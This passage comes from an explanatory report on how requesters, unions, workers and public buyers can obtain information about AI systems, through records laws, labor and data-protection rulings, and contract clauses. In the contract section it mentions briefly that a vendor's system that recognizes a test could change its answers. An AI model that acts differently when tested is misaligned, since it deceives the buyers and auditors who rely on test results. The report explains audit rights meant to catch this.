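| Brauneis and Goodman, US | Algorithms and development records for six programs | Algorithm and development details from one county | Results in 2018 |
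| Rotterdam, Netherlands | Code, model and data | All three | Results in 2023, without a court ruling |
| Debat Direct, Netherlands | App's source code | Refused | Ended in court |
| New Flyer, Los Angeles | Wage and job records | Many of the documents | More than 18 months in court |
| Kawasaki, New York | Contract-compliance data and audits | Much of the data secret; audits undecided in October 2026 | More than three years |

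A different European right applies directly to private companies, but only the person affected can use it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a complaint against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit check had led a phone company to refuse a woman a contract. The court held that data-protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give that part to a court or the data-protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

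Azuaje Pirela and Ordelin Font (2026) study the conflict between algorithmic transparency and intellectual property in five disputes, including this case and BOSCO. The two rights complement each other because a rejected applicant can learn why a system turned her down, while a requester with the code or a large sample of decisions can find out whether it makes the same mistake with other people.

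### Officials' conversations with chatbots

Requesters have had quicker results with a newer kind of record, public employees' conversations with tools such as ChatGPT. Cities in Washington State released two years of these conversations without a court order. The Texas Department of Transportation also released conversations, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), by the lawyer Steve Zansberg.

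Reporters learned from the Washington conversations how officials used ChatGPT, which no model card or test score could have revealed. Bellingham's mayor sent the state a letter asking for money for a Native American tribe, and half of it came word for word from ChatGPT. Other conversations led to allegations of bid-rigging.

Other public bodies have refused such requests. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) withheld the prompts and responses its staff used in writing policy, citing the exemption for internal deliberation. The Department of Government Efficiency turned down a similar request. Colorado Springs refused to give a television station its mayor's conversations, arguing in part that they were work product for an elected official.

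As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether officials' conversations with chatbots are public records. Zansberg expects judges to ask, as they did with emails and text messages, whether the conversation counts as a record of the public body and, if so, whether an exemption applies. The argument that a conversation is exempt as deliberation probably has some force when an official uses a chatbot to think through an unfinished policy. It seems weaker when the official asks for a summary of public comments or copies the answer into a letter.

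Zansberg argues that the public is also entitled to know about the data and programming behind the answers. A city that subscribes to ChatGPT has neither, so it could not release them even if a court agreed. The conversations themselves usually lack the other log fields that an auditor would need to explain an error. They are good evidence of what officials asked and how they used the answers. They also show how a chatbot performed for those officials, but they provide little evidence about the chatbot that the same city offers its residents.

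A requester should name the tools, departments and dates, and ask for the files in the tool's export format. It also helps to ask whether employees use personal accounts. California's supreme court ruled in 2017 that messages about public business can be public records even when an employee keeps them in a private account. The same reasoning seems to cover a private ChatGPT account, but the agency would have to rely on the employee to find and hand over the conversations.

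### The US government's review of frontier models

Some requesters want to know how a government itself evaluates the most advanced models. In August 2026 the White House introduced what it describes as a voluntary framework for reviewing certain models before their release, but it disclosed few details. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a FOIA request that Protect Democracy, the advocacy group that employs Allen, made that month for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies.

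On September 1, Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to enforce the request. The group also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply before the case is decided. Such an order could matter a great deal because a model may go through the review and reach the public long before an ordinary FOIA case ends.

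The government wrote the framework, so it can't easily call the whole document a company's confidential information. It may have other grounds for refusing, such as security or internal deliberation. A request for the test results that developers submitted would be much harder to win. Developers keep many of those results private, and a company that takes part voluntarily will probably ask for an assurance of privacy. That is almost exactly the situation in *Argus Leader*. Even if Protect Democracy wins completely, the public might therefore learn how the government reviews a model but not how any particular model performed.

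### Overloaded records offices

The offices that receive all these requests are struggling to keep up. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026), US federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests last year, and Ann Arbor, Michigan, received 937, up from 581 in 2021. The article also reports that two companies that sell information about government customers, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year, and that a third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day.

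AI also makes it easier for individuals to write requests. David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that AI had written some or all of at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July. Some of the people who used AI may have a good reason to ask and would not otherwise have known how. But every request takes up a small office's time. In Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 residents, the clerk handles requests alongside budgets and tax disputes.

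States have begun to limit records requests. California has declared that AI systems are not members of the public, but a union that drafts its request with a chatbot should be unaffected, since the union is still the one asking. Indiana's law is more worrying for researchers. It lets agencies charge people from other states, handle residents' requests first, and deny requests they suspect are data scraping. A clerk could easily have mistaken Brauneis and Goodman's project, with 42 similar requests in 23 states, for scraping. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that states may restrict their records laws to their own citizens, so a requester from another state may need a local partner.

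Almost 20% of agencies that responded to a National Archives survey used AI or machine learning to process records requests, according to Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026). The Archives warned that such tools can't replace a professional's judgment about exemptions. An agency could also treat the details of its redaction software as the vendor's trade secret. The Brechner FOI Project's *Study* (2025) describes a proposal to clarify the trade-secret exemption so that agencies can't do this.

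Commercial requesters cause much of the workload, but Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of what they spend on those requesters. She recommends publishing commonly requested information without waiting for anyone to ask. A city could do this for its AI systems by posting each contract, the current settings and the results of its own tests. That would spare the clerk repeated requests without a rule that penalizes journalists for the behavior of data brokers.

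### Which records a requester can expect

Public-records law works best for documents that the public body using the AI system wrote or uses every day. These include contracts, invoices, settings, training manuals, complaints, emails with the vendor, and the public body's own evaluations. Officials' chatbot conversations are often available too. Residents' conversations are harder to get because they contain personal information. Requesters can realistically get source code mainly when the public body owns the program, and even then they may need a lawyer and years of effort.

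Public-records requests seldom produce information about a private developer's model, even when everyone acts in good faith. A city that uses a closed model has no weights or training data to release, and it may not have a direct contract with the developer. If the developer or vendor sends the city confidential test results, the business exemption may cover them, and the company can sue to block their release if the city disagrees. Regulators receive more information, but the EU's AI Act, for example, requires them to protect trade secrets.

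Someone checking Denver's chatbot, Sunny, could reasonably ask the city for its contract with Citibot, any instructions and settings the city has on file, complaints about wrong answers, and any tests that city employees ran. The requester could then ask Sunny the questions from those complaints and see whether it still gets them wrong. If Denver never obtained Citibot's own test results, a request to the city will probably not produce them.

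## Information rights of unions and workers

Public-records law rarely covers the software that a private company uses to hire, schedule or discipline people, but a union can ask the company directly for information about it. In the United States, the union's right to an answer comes from the duty to bargain in good faith, which the National Labor Relations Act imposes on most private employers. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, enforces the duty, and federal appeals courts review its orders.

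American workers without a union have no general right of this kind. California is a partial exception. Starting January 1, 2027, regulations that the state approved in 2025 let people ask many businesses to explain certain automated decisions, including decisions about their jobs.

### The duty to furnish information

Two Supreme Court cases set the basic rules for union information requests. In *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing* (1956), a company told its union it could not afford a raise and refused to show any figures. The Court agreed with the NLRB that such a refusal can be bad-faith bargaining. In *NLRB v. Acme Industrial* (1967), a union learned that machinery was leaving a plant and asked where it was going and why. The Court held that the information only had to be probably relevant to the union's work, a test similar to the one for exchanging documents before a trial.

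A union can cite *Truitt* when an employer praises a tool. For example, if the employer tells the union that its call-scoring software is 95% accurate, the union can request the test behind that number.

A union does not have to explain why it wants information about the pay, hours, discipline or other working conditions of the people it represents (the bargaining unit), because the law presumes that this information is relevant. For anything else, the union has to give a reason, though the Third Circuit described this burden as light in *Crozer-Chester Medical Center v. NLRB* (2020). Job applicants, for example, are outside the unit, so a union that wants to check a hiring tool for bias should say that its members apply for promotions through the same tool, or that the union contract forbids discrimination, if either is true.

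The employer must also answer requests it thinks are improper. The lawyers Bak-Boychuk and Johns describe a case where the trucking company IronTiger waited four and a half months before acknowledging a request, then called it irrelevant and burdensome. A judge found that the information was irrelevant, but the NLRB still ruled against IronTiger for not replying in time. One board member dissented, warning that unions would now use requests to harass employers.

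In *OS-DB-JV-2, LLC* (2026), the NLRB applied the duty to a company that cleans and maintains veterans' hospitals in Puerto Rico. The union had asked for payroll records, schedules and leave balances. The company supplied none of them, replying instead with short statements about its policies and references to the union contract. The board ruled that an employer must tell the union if it doesn't have a requested record or has it only in another format. If a request is too broad, the employer must still supply the relevant part. An employer therefore can't answer a request for a scheduling tool's records by sending the tool's user policy.

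### Confidentiality

Employers often refuse to show a vendor's contract because it contains a secrecy clause. *Crozer-Chester* suggests that such a clause is not enough on its own to justify refusing. In January 2016, a hospital company in Pennsylvania told its staff that a buyer had agreed to take it over and described what would happen to their jobs and pensions. The nurses' union asked for the whole sale agreement. The company called it confidential and offered to discuss releasing the relevant parts, but the union insisted on the full document.

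The court held that the company had to hand over the relevant parts and explain what it was withholding. A confidentiality agreement is "ultimately just a contract", and two companies can't use one to cancel a duty under labor law. But the court also overturned the NLRB's order to release the entire document, which had 77 exhibits and schedules, because nobody had shown that all of it was relevant. One judge would have given the union nothing, since it had refused to narrow its request. A union that asks for an AI vendor's contract would be wise to list the subjects that concern it, such as monitoring, data retention and discipline, and to ask for every clause on those subjects.

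Real trade secrets and private data get more protection. The Supreme Court's closest case to a dispute over scoring software is *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), which concerned a paper aptitude test for power-plant jobs. The union wanted the test questions, the answer sheets and its members' scores. The company had already given it the studies meant to show that the test predicted performance, and was willing to show the questions to a psychologist of the union's choice and release the scores of anyone who consented. The Court ruled that the NLRB had gone too far in ordering the company to give the tests directly to the union and to release scores without consent.

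By analogy, a union has a good claim to a hiring tool's validation studies. It could see individual scores with consent, and perhaps with codes in place of names. The employer will probably resist disclosing the tool's scoring rules, but the union can propose that an independent expert review them under a confidentiality agreement. Public records law usually does not allow this compromise for trade secrets, because a document released to one requester is open to all.

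### Material that only the vendor holds

An employer that doesn't have the information a union requests must make a reasonable effort to get it. The Maine Labor Relations Board's *University of Maine Graduate Workers Union, UAW v. University of Maine System* (2025) collects the federal decisions on this duty. The NLRB found violations where an employer could have asked a subcontractor or staffing agency for the information but didn't. A federal appeals court faulted the bakery company Sara Lee for failing to make a good-faith inquiry.

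The Maine case did not involve AI, but it shows how much effort the board expected. Graduate workers at the state university wanted to know how many of them had claimed compensation for injuries at work. The university sent totals for all its employees, because neither it nor its insurer tracked graduate workers separately. The board said the university had a list of those workers and should have sent it to the insurer with a request for their claims. Similarly, if a vendor says its software does not break down scores by bargaining unit, an employer could send the vendor a list of the unit's workers and ask for their scores.

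If the vendor refuses, the employer has probably met its duty, and labor law gives the union no claim against the vendor. The union has reason to ask for copies of the employer's letter to the vendor and the reply, because the cases depend on whether the employer really asked. The developer of the underlying model is even harder for the union to reach. A teachers' union has reached an agreement directly with Anthropic, but few unions could do the same.

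### Fifteen months in Maine

A union can win a dispute over an information request and still get the information too late to use it. The Maine union sent its request on November 6, 2023, four days before negotiations over its first contract began. The request had 50 numbered items, or 160 counting subparts, and the union asked for everything within 15 days. The university said it would need six months.

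After more than four months, the university had sent nothing for 34 of the 50 items, apart from some that student-privacy law covered. The union filed a complaint in March 2024, and the university supplied most of the rest between June and the hearing in September. The board ruled in February 2025 that the response had been too slow, even for a large request handled by a short-staffed office. It gave the university another 90 days to supply the missing items.

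The university had argued that some items would require contacting dozens of departments. The board rejected this argument because the university had raised it far too late and had not tried emailing the departments. For one item, a list of offices set aside for graduate workers, the university asked its campuses and learned that nobody kept one. The board accepted that answer but held that it had come too late.

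The union also lost time. In February, the university asked it to limit the request to the two campuses where 99% of the union's members worked, but the union agreed only after filing the complaint. A narrower first request would have left the university with fewer excuses.

The federal process can take even longer. The janitors' union in Puerto Rico waited 27 months for the NLRB's order, which required the company to supply the records and post a notice. The Pennsylvania nurses waited more than four and a half years for a ruling that left part of the dispute undecided. The state's attorney general had given them the main text of the sale agreement within five months, because the company had filed it in court.

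Few AI logs would survive such a delay, so a union's first letter should ask the employer to preserve the records and to tell the vendor to do the same.

### Two model requests

Two American unions have published information requests that their local branches can adapt. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), which represents telephone, call-center and media workers, among others, issued *Sample Requests for Information on Workplace Artificial Intelligence Technologies* in 2025. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the largest union of US federal workers, includes a shorter request in its *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

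In the first section, CWA asks the employer to list every AI tool that affects unit members, whether or not the members use it themselves, including tools run by contractors and tools still under consideration. For each tool, it asks the employer to describe the purpose, the data, the management decisions that rely on the output, and the managers who can see that output. The union also asks to meet whoever is evaluating the tools.

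The second section covers a single tool in much more detail. In it, CWA requests the tool's tasks and its "specific objectives, parameters and weightings". Other clauses cover new or lost duties, the reports managers receive, tests for discrimination, human review and appeals. On procurement, CWA requests the call for bids, the winning bid, the correspondence and the final contract. It also requests the results of any pilot, the training materials, the plan for disciplining workers based on the tool's output, and the rules on who may keep or resell the data. The last clauses cover costs, expected savings and future staffing. CWA also advises local unions to request a demonstration that includes the supervisors' screens.

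CWA states in its opening that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining, though many employers would reply that buying software is their own decision. A union can usually get information about a tool's effects without settling that dispute, because an employer that may make a decision alone often still has to bargain over its effects. The Pennsylvania hospital company, for instance, had to bargain over what the sale would do to the nurses, but not over the sale itself.

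AFGE's request has twelve items and a 14-day deadline. The union asks for a list of programs, their version numbers and start dates, what they do, and the guidance that the vendor and the agency have issued. Five items cover who has received training, when, and what sessions are planned. The last item is the vendor contract, especially any waiver of liability. The agency must name the official responsible and the legal basis for any refusal, and must say who has the material if someone else does.

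Federal workers have a narrower right than private-sector workers, under a different law. Their union must show a "particularized need" for the information, and the agency must provide only data that it normally keeps and can reasonably supply. A March 2025 executive order excluded many agencies from that law, and unions challenged the order in court.

| What the union asks for | Template | Kind of material | Does the private-sector duty plausibly cover it? |
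|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools in use, with their purposes | Both | Document | Yes, for tools that affect unit members |
| Version numbers and start dates | AFGE | Document | Probably |
| Vendor contract | Both | Document | The clauses that bear on working conditions |
| Bids and vendor correspondence | CWA | Document | In part, if the union explains why |
| Tools under consideration | CWA | Document | Doubtful until the employer has a real plan |
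| Expected savings and tax credits | CWA | Document | Mostly not, unless the employer relies on costs in bargaining |
| Expected effect on staffing | CWA | Document | Probably |
| Pilot results and discrimination tests | CWA | Evaluation result | Yes, where they concern unit members' work |
| Parameters and weightings | CWA | Internals | Probably relevant, but the vendor may have a strong secrecy claim |
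| Records of individual decisions | Neither | Log | Yes, for decisions about unit members |
| Source code or model weights | Neither | Internals | Unlikely, and the employer rarely has them |

These are predictions based on cases about payroll records, aptitude tests and sale agreements. How the duty applies to most of these AI records is largely untested.

Both templates leave out the records that would best show how a tool treats workers. CWA asks for a sample report and a description of the data, while AFGE asks for neither test results nor logs. Yet the outcome of a disciplinary flag or a scheduling decision is close to the center of what labor law presumes relevant. A union could add a clause like this:

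> For each unit employee whom the tool scored, ranked or flagged between March 1 and August 31, please provide:
>
> 1. The date the tool did so, and its version and settings at the time.
> 2. The data the tool used about the employee, and the score or recommendation it gave.
> 3. What the manager decided, and whether that decision overrode the tool.
> 4. Any later correction or appeal.
>
> You may replace names with codes if you use the same code for a person throughout. Please keep these records until we have agreed on how to share them. If only the vendor has them, please ask the vendor and send us its reply.

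With these records, a union could count how often managers overrule the tool and compare the reasons for a flag with what happened on a shift. CWA's demonstration would not allow that, because the vendor chooses the examples.

### Google and the Michigan nurses

A request can fail if it strays too far from working conditions. Ascension, a large American hospital chain, was moving patients' records to Google's cloud in a program called Project Nightingale. Google's software analyzed the records and suggested changes to patients' care, which a doctor had to approve. According to the Harvard law student Bouverat, the Michigan Nurses Association asked an Ascension hospital for four things:

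1. The names of nurses whose own health information had gone to Google.
2. The consent forms that staff had signed.
3. The names of nurses who might appear in patient charts that Google had received.
4. The contract between Ascension and Google.

The hospital refused to provide any of the items, saying they were irrelevant to bargaining, and also cited medical-privacy law for the first three. The labor board's lawyers agreed that the request was irrelevant.

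Bouverat presents this opinion as a ruling that employers need not disclose how they decide to use new technology, but it was only an advice memo from the office of the general counsel, who decides which complaints to prosecute. The NLRB's *Advice Memos* page describes such memos as directions to dismiss a charge, so the board's members never decided the question. The NLRB's *Ascension Borgess Hospital* docket shows that the same union filed a charge over withheld information in March 2020 and withdrew it in January 2021. This is probably the same dispute, although the docket does not mention Google.

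The lawyers' reasoning is fairly convincing for the first two items. If a nurse is also a patient, sharing her medical record affects her privacy as a patient, and a union bargains for her as an employee. (It would be different if the hospital had used her health data to manage her work or her insurance.)

It is weaker for the third item. A patient's chart can show which nurse gave a drug and when, and software could turn thousands of charts into a measure of each nurse's speed or errors. If the contract says whether Ascension or Google was allowed to do this, the hospital would owe the union at least that clause under *Crozer-Chester*. If the hospital objects on privacy grounds, it should also offer a compromise, such as giving the number of nurses instead of their names, rather than refusing outright.

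The union might have done better to ask whether anyone could use the program to evaluate or discipline nurses, and what new tasks its suggestions gave them. Those questions concern working conditions under any interpretation of the law.

### The Houston teachers

Texas bars most public employees from collective bargaining, so teachers in Houston could not rely on an employer's duty to furnish information and used the Constitution instead. The school district had been rating teachers with EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS. EVAAS estimated how much a teacher had added to students' progress by comparing the students' test scores with those of other students in the state. The district could end a teacher's employment because of low ratings.

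SAS treated its formula and code as trade secrets. Teachers received scores that neither they nor the district could recalculate. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge rejected the teachers' equal protection claim and found that the district could rationally use their scores even if the scores were imprecise. But he allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, because teachers had a protected interest in their jobs and, without access to the equations, code and assumptions, had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

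The district acknowledged that a typing mistake or a fault in the code could produce a wrong score. It was reluctant to correct wrong scores because each score depended on the others, and a new calculation could change them all.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal its formula. He reasoned that if a public employer makes such serious decisions with a secret algorithm, the proper remedy is to stop the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The case thus let teachers challenge the use of the scores without letting them check whether any score was right.

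The school board let the SAS contract lapse in 2016, and the two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss a teacher as long as the teacher could not verify them, and it paid $237,000 in legal fees. The settlement binds only Houston, and the argument works only against public employers, because the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure does not apply to private ones.

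### Works councils in Europe

In much of Europe, employees elect a works council, which deals with management inside a company and is legally separate from a union. German councils have some of the strongest rights. An employer that plans to use AI must inform the council in good time and provide the documents the council needs. The council can call in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Employers used to dispute whether an expert was necessary, but since 2021 German law has assumed that one is whenever a council has to assess AI. The two sides still have to agree on the choice of expert and the cost.

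In Germany, an employer also needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can therefore withhold its agreement until it sees the system's test results, which an American union usually can't do.

This power has limits. In January 2024 a labor court in Hamburg rejected a works council's request to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT in a browser with their own accounts. The court found that the company was not monitoring employees, because it could not see what they typed. The council would have had a much better case if the company had bought a business version with logs that managers could read.

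French works councils have to give an opinion before an employer introduces important new technology, and they can appoint an expert. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend AI tools because it had started piloting them before the council had finished its work. Spain goes further in what it requires employers to disclose. Since 2021 they have had to tell works councils which parameters and rules underlie any algorithm that affects working conditions or hiring.

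The AI Act will add a basic EU-wide duty for employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Like the Act's logging rules, this duty won't apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Drivers who work through an app often have no works council, because the company does not treat them as employees. Some have used data-protection law instead. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets anyone ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. It also gives people the right to an explanation that the Austrian phone customer relied on, which applies when software alone made a decision with serious effects.

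British and Portuguese drivers sued Uber and its rival Ola in Amsterdam, with support from Britain's App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps workers obtain their data. A lower court granted little of what they sought in 2021. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them in three judgments.

In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected what looked like fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the reasons. In the others, the drivers won access to information about how Uber's software assigned trips and set fares, and about Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles for individual drivers. Neither company persuaded the court that trade secrets justified a complete refusal. The court also rejected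 the objection that the drivers wanted the data for a collective campaign, because people don't have to give a reason for requesting their own data.

In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because, after losing the case, it had still not properly explained some of the account closures.

These rights belong to each driver separately. A union can ask its members to make requests and can then pool the answers, which may show, for instance, that two drivers at the same place and time received different offers. But drivers who volunteer are not a random sample, so the pooled answers may make a problem look more common than it is.

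A regulator can investigate how a company treats all its workers. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically closing or suspending accounts without giving drivers adequate human review or proper information. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, and that Uber planned to appeal. Those drivers did not have to prove how the software worked. However, a fine goes to the state, and a driver who wants to know why an account was closed still has to request that information.

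Unions have also won cases without seeing the algorithm. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose ranking system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The Italian unions that sued were able to show how the ranking treated absences, and discrimination law then required Deliveroo to justify that treatment.

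### The Platform Work Directive

A 2024 EU directive gives workers' representatives their own right to this information. It applies to digital labor platforms, which are companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organize work through an app or website. About 43 million people in the EU do such work.

| What representatives can demand | When |
|---|---|
| Which automated systems monitor workers or make decisions about them, what data the systems use, and the main parameters with their relative importance | Before the platform introduces or changes a system, and on request |
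| The grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment | Same |
| The platform's assessment of risks to personal data | When the platform has carried it out |
| The platform's evaluation of how automated decisions affect workers | At least every two years |
| Help from an expert of their choice | When they need it to examine a new system or a major change |

A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. Individual workers can demand that a human explain a decision, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. In a lawsuit under the directive, a court can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential material if the court protects it.

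Representatives get documents and evaluation results, in the terms used for the American templates. The directive's list does not include source code, weights or complete decision logs. An expert could still test a claim about parameters against data that individual drivers have obtained. For example, if the platform says that refusing a trip has no effect on later offers, the drivers' records may show otherwise.

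The right to consultation and a paid expert covers only people who count as employees. Representatives of self-employed drivers get much of the information but have to pay for their own expert. The directive presumes that drivers are employees when the platform controls their work, which makes their status easier to show, but a platform can contest this.

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had rules on the employment status of platform workers. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published a plan. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and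 Denmark, that had not published a draft. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labor laws while implementing the directive (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

In Germany, a works council at a food-delivery subcontractor negotiates with a company that may never have seen how the platform's app ranks riders. An American union faces a similar problem when its employer has to ask a vendor for information. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a proposal from Germany's upper house to make the platforms employ their riders directly instead of through subcontractors.

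The European Commission can take late countries to court, and the fines can be large. Germany had to pay €34 million over an earlier directive on whistleblowers. But a directive generally creates no duties for a private company until a country has put it into national law. A union in Italy can now ask a delivery platform for its parameters under the new rules. A union in Germany still has to rely on works-council law where a council exists, and otherwise on riders' individual requests under the GDPR.

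## Clauses in purchase contracts

A buyer can write a right to information into the purchase contract instead of relying on a law. The clause binds the vendor directly, which labor law and public-records law rarely do.

A buyer such as a city has the most bargaining power before it signs, while vendors are still competing. It can ask every bidder for test results and score the answers along with the price. A year after signing, the city has connected its data, trained its staff and sent residents to the new service, so switching vendors is hard. The vendor can then refuse to grant any right the contract left out, or charge for it. The city regains some bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

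### The parts of an information clause

For the housing-aid assistant in earlier examples, a city could propose these terms:

> 1. Before the city accepts the assistant, the vendor will provide the model's full version label, the system prompt, the filter settings, a list of data sources, and every test result it relies on, with the test questions.
> 2. The vendor will correct these documents within ten days of any change.
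> 3. The city, or an assessor it chooses, may test the assistant that residents use at any time and without warning. It may also inspect the records behind any result the vendor has reported.
> 4. The vendor will store each conversation for twelve months, with the fields listed in the annex, and will let the city export the records at no charge.
> 5. The vendor will give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, system prompt, filters or data sources, and will keep the old version available for comparison. It may make an urgent security fix at once if it tells the city within a day.
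> 6. The city may publish its own test results and the vendor's summaries. The vendor will mark any trade secret on delivery. The city may show marked material to an assessor or a union that agrees to keep it confidential.
> 7. If the vendor breaks one of these terms and does not fix the breach within 30 days of written notice, the city may withhold a fifth of each payment until it does. After 60 days the city may end the contract without charge.

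Item 3, the audit right, allows tests "without warning" because a vendor that recognizes a test can change the system's answers. The vendor may fairly object that large tests cost money and slow the service, so the two sides can agree on a monthly limit on testing.

Buyers can easily overlook item 6. Some software licenses forbid customers from publishing any test results. The Kawasaki ruling suggests that a vendor's duty to report to a public body doesn't guarantee that the public can read the reports. If the vendor has to mark its secrets on delivery, the city can dispute excessive secrecy claims immediately, rather than years later when a journalist requests the document.

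The remedy in item 7 starts small because a late document is unlikely to make a city shut down a service that residents use, and the vendor knows this. But the city might well withhold part of a payment.

### The US budget office's list

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) already tells federal agencies to request some of this when they buy a large language model. The document, by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is usually known as M-26-04. It implements a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

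Agencies must request four items from every vendor:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

Leading developers publish most of this anyway, so an agency could collect much of it without a contract. The contract mainly adds legal force. Vought tells agencies to describe the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that M-26-04 doesn't ban any particular model and only requires agencies to demand information.

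A vendor that breaks a material term also risks a case under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field*, a commentary for contractors, warns that reports from federal users could increase that risk. A whistleblower inside the company can start such a case on the government's behalf, so a written promise about testing may matter even if the agency never checks it.

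The optional list is more useful for learning how a system behaves in use. Depending on its plans for the model, an agency may ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and attempts to provoke biased answers. It may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and for scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can ask what the vendor changed, including its own filters, prompts and further training, which the developer's model card cannot contain.

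Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, terms that compel a vendor to disclose weights. For most purposes, agencies lose little by following this advice, because they can learn more about error rates from extra test questions than from the weights.

The rules have some large gaps. They exempt national security systems, models that an agency obtains under a free open-source license, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should amend a contract before extending it. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

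### How the Energy Department applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, includes a complete clause for them to copy. The clause requires the contractor to provide much of the information on OMB's optional list whenever the department asks. The contractor must describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behavior, any adversarial testing before release, and its monitoring afterward.

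The clause also requires features that let the department log and audit interactions, and an annual check that the system still complies. The contractor must give advance written notice of material changes that are reasonably likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. If it fails to fix a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

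The letter tells officials to set minimum accuracy thresholds when they invite bids. This may be its most valuable instruction, because a threshold gives an auditor a specific claim to check. For example, a requirement that at least 95% of answers about eligibility be correct is much easier to enforce than a promise of truth-seeking.

Some of the drafting is careless. The contractor must test for bias using "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes the questions. The contractor runs those tests itself, although the department can ask for documents describing the methods and results. The letter mentions independent testing, but the clause gives the department no express right to run its own tests on the live system. Under the clause, each contracting officer decides how long a contractor has to fix a violation (the cure period).

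Under the letter, the clause applies only to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It does not apply to the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories. The department says it will issue separate guidance for those contracts.

### Does M-26-04 test the right things?

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that a vendor could satisfy M-26-04 without telling an agency much. The memo sets no minimum level of detail for a model card, so a page of generalities would satisfy it. Hickok notes that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". M-26-04 also relies on scores from the vendor's own tests and doesn't mention independent evaluation, which Hickok says an April 2025 OMB memorandum requires. The optional list covers a vendor's changes to the model but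 not the datasets and tools the developer obtained from other companies.

Hickok also objects that complaints about wrong or biased answers go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. This is true of complaints made under the fourth item on the compulsory list. But Vought separately requires every agency to set up a process for its own users to report such answers, so a federal employee's complaint should reach the agency. Members of the public may be able to complain only to the vendor.

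The political purpose creates a different problem, because a test of whether a model favors one party doesn't show whether a benefits chatbot gives the right income limit. Corynne McSherry of EFF told FedScoop that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people", and worried that officials could use the term to reject a vendor over content they dislike. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, called the neutrality requirement unworkable technically and contractually.

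The criticism applies less to the truth-seeking principle, which covers ordinary factual accuracy. The Energy Department's clause calls for benchmarks "in domains relevant to the Government's use". An official can therefore use the same paperwork to check answers about housing aid, though M-26-04 doesn't require anyone to do so.

### The General Services Administration's clause

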